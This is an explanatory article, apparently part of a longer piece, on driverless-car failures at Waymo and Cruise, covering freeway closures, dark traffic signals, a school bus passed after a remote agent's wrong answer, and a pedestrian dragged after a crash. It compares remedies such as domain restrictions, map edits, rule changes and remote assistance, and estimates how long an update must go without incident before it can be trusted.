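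In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing all the traffic on a freeway, which is called a traffic break. The robotaxi drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, Rivers reports. A traffic break has no cones or signs, so a car could recognise every construction zone and still miss that the road ahead is closed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

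The number of events fell only slightly, from 13 in 38 days before the June remedy to 11 in 40 days in the autumn. These counts are hard to compare because Waymo had suspended freeway trips for part of the spring, and by autumn it had more cars and a larger service area. The cars may have improved considerably per freeway mile or not at all, and the notices don't give the freeway mileage needed to tell which.

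### Dark traffic lights and the people who answer

In December 2025 a fire caused a large power cut in San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at traffic lights that had gone dark. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a brief secondary account, reports that the cars blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

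Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the software continues to drive. A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents who each answer two questions a minute, so the team can answer 40 a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 questions arrive each minute, well within the team's capacity. But suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every six minutes of driving. The queue grows until the average wait reaches 14 minutes.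 Each car then spends 14 of every 20 minutes standing at a junction, so about 560 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment.

Doubling the number of agents would cut the wait to four minutes. Letting the cars cross most dark signals without contacting an agent would remove the queue, and Waymo chose roughly this approach. It said it would give cars information about the outage so that they could cross more decisively. However, nobody checks those crossings, and only another large power cut will fully test the change.

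Remote workers can also answer wrongly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, describes an example in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, two months after the school-bus fix, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus picking up children. The software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

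The NTSB's findings are preliminary, but this sequence exposes a gap that changing the driving software's priorities would not close. A developer could prove that the car never leaves while bus_signals_active is true. That proof would still have held on 12 January, because a person supplied the wrong value.

The car had already stopped when it requested an agent's help. Waiting another minute unnecessarily would have annoyed a few drivers, but leaving too early could have killed a child. A safer design would therefore require more evidence to go than to stay, perhaps from a second agent. Otherwise, even careful agents may not be good enough. If a fleet meets 1,000 signalling school buses a day, refers one in 50 to an agent and gets a wrong answer 1 percent of the time, an agent will wrongly tell a car to go about once every five days.

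Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered. Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the December recall. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is fair if the aim is to do better than the average driver, but a parent at the bus stop would probably expect the robotaxi to obey the law.

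### When pulling over was the wrong response

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a much more serious failure in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7 mph. Cruise's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic.

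The fault here was in the fallback manoeuvre itself. The car pulled over, which is usually safer than stopping in a lane. Even a proof that the manoeuvre avoids other vehicles would not have revealed the danger if it was based on the assumption that nobody was under the car.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and the state's DMV accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo lost freeway service after its closed-lane incidents but kept operating on surface streets. The severity of the injury explains some of the difference, but regulators also find it hard to approve a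 limited return to service if they don't trust the company's reports.

### Whether a proof would have prevented these failures

The school-bus and flood notices, like the roadworks one, don't mention formal verification, so they provide no evidence that a developer gave up a driving ability to get a proof. They also can't show that proofs are useless, because nobody has published a proof meant to cover these situations.

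A proof over a narrow model would have missed most of these gaps. The RSS distance rule does not cover a flooded road with no other cars on it. A trajectory checker that relies on a map to tell which lanes are open would approve a path through a closed lane if the lane was empty. Neither the rule nor the checker would represent a queue for remote assistance.

The school-bus fault is different because it came from a conflict between two things the car was supposed to do. If the engineers had written "wait for the bus" and "do not hold up priority vehicles" as formal rules, a model checker could have searched for a case in which the car obeys the second and breaks the first. It could have tried every prediction of what the bus would do next, including those that only appeared after the August release. This search might well have found the conflict before any child was exposed to it, although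 it would not have prevented the agent's wrong answer in January.

Four of these cases come from Waymo because it has by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States and so encounters more rare situations than its competitors. A smaller developer with no recalls for floods or school buses may have safer software, or it may not have driven enough to discover similar faults.

### Choosing a response

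Waymo combined several kinds of response in most of these cases. The times in the table come from its notices, except for remote assistance.

| Response | Speed | Coverage lost | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict the domain | within a day of the flood and of the May roadworks incidents | all freeway trips, or service during heavy rain | easy for a road type, hard for weather |
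| Edit the map | same day for roads likely to flood | a few roads or ramps | whether the map includes every closure the road authority has announced |
| Change a rule or its priority | 6 days from decision to first cars, 18 to all | little, mostly longer waits | whether the car obeys the rule when its inputs are right |
| Improve recognition, for instance by retraining | 4 weeks from restriction to first cars, 6 to all | none directly | error rates on a representative set of scenes |
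| Ask a remote human | seconds, if an agent is free | none until requests pile up | error rates and waiting times |

Restricting the domain is the best first response when a developer can draw a clear boundary. After 11 November, anyone who saw a driverless Waymo carrying passengers on an American freeway would have known that something was wrong. The restriction of 6 November was less clear-cut because it left cars on the freeway and was meant only to keep them away from closed lanes. It depended on knowing where the closures were, and it failed within three days. The weather limits had a similar weakness, because the developer has to predict which roads will flood.

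A complete freeway ban removes a lot of coverage. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that a ban can change the routes, length and price of trips. A 30-kilometre journey takes 20 minutes at 90 km/h and an hour at 30 km/h. A ban also moves the cars onto streets with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, and American freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. If a trip still takes place, avoiding the freeway may therefore replace one risk with another.

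The restriction that Waymo refused would have reduced service less. If Austin's school buses operate for two hours in the morning and two in the afternoon on 180 days a year, stopping at those times would remove 720 hours of service, or about 8 percent of the year. The share of trips lost would be higher, since people travel to work at the same times. But the limit can be enforced with just a clock, and it would have prevented the incidents that occurred during those hours after the software fix. Given what happened in January, Waymo should probably have accepted the restriction until it had evidence that the fix worked.

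Map edits suit the Phoenix closures, which the notice describes as planned in advance. A company that receives the plans can remove a closed ramp from its routes for the night and lose almost no coverage. The method fails when a crew starts early, moves its cones or closes a lane after a crash, so it works best when the car can also recognize closures itself.

A changed rule is the easiest of the software responses to verify. An engineer can test the school-bus rule in thousands of simulated scenes, or prove that a simplified planner obeys it. Better recognition can't be checked in these ways, and changing a learned component can cause trouble elsewhere, as the new prediction method did in August 2025. But only better recognition could let a car recognise an unannounced closure by itself, so developers who want their cars to drive on freeways will need it before long.

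### How long a fix has to hold

A few weeks without incidents after an update are weak evidence that it worked. The 13 roadworks incidents in spring 2026 happened on only three days. Cars that run the same software may all fail at similar closures on the same night, so it is safer to count days with incidents than cars. There were three such days in 38, or about one every 13 days.

If the update had changed nothing and bad days still came at random at that rate, the chance of two quiet weeks would be about one in three. By the rule of three, a quiet run would have to last 38 days before its chance fell to 5 percent. To show with the same confidence that the update had made bad days ten times rarer, Waymo would have needed 380 quiet days of similar driving.

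Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and the incidents in the November recall began no earlier than 1 October, at least 98 days later. If no incidents occurred in between, the update passed the 38-day test but fell far short of the 380-day one. The update probably improved the cars, but it was too soon to conclude that they could handle freeway closures, especially as Waymo enlarged its California service area in August, which exposed them to different roadworks.

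California's DMV says it will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Test drivers can collect that evidence in less than 380 days. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. If it sends those cars to roadworks every night, they can encounter more of the difficult closures in a month than the passenger fleet does in a year. Most of those closures will be planned, with cones and signs, so Waymo will also have to stage police traffic breaks and badly placed cones.
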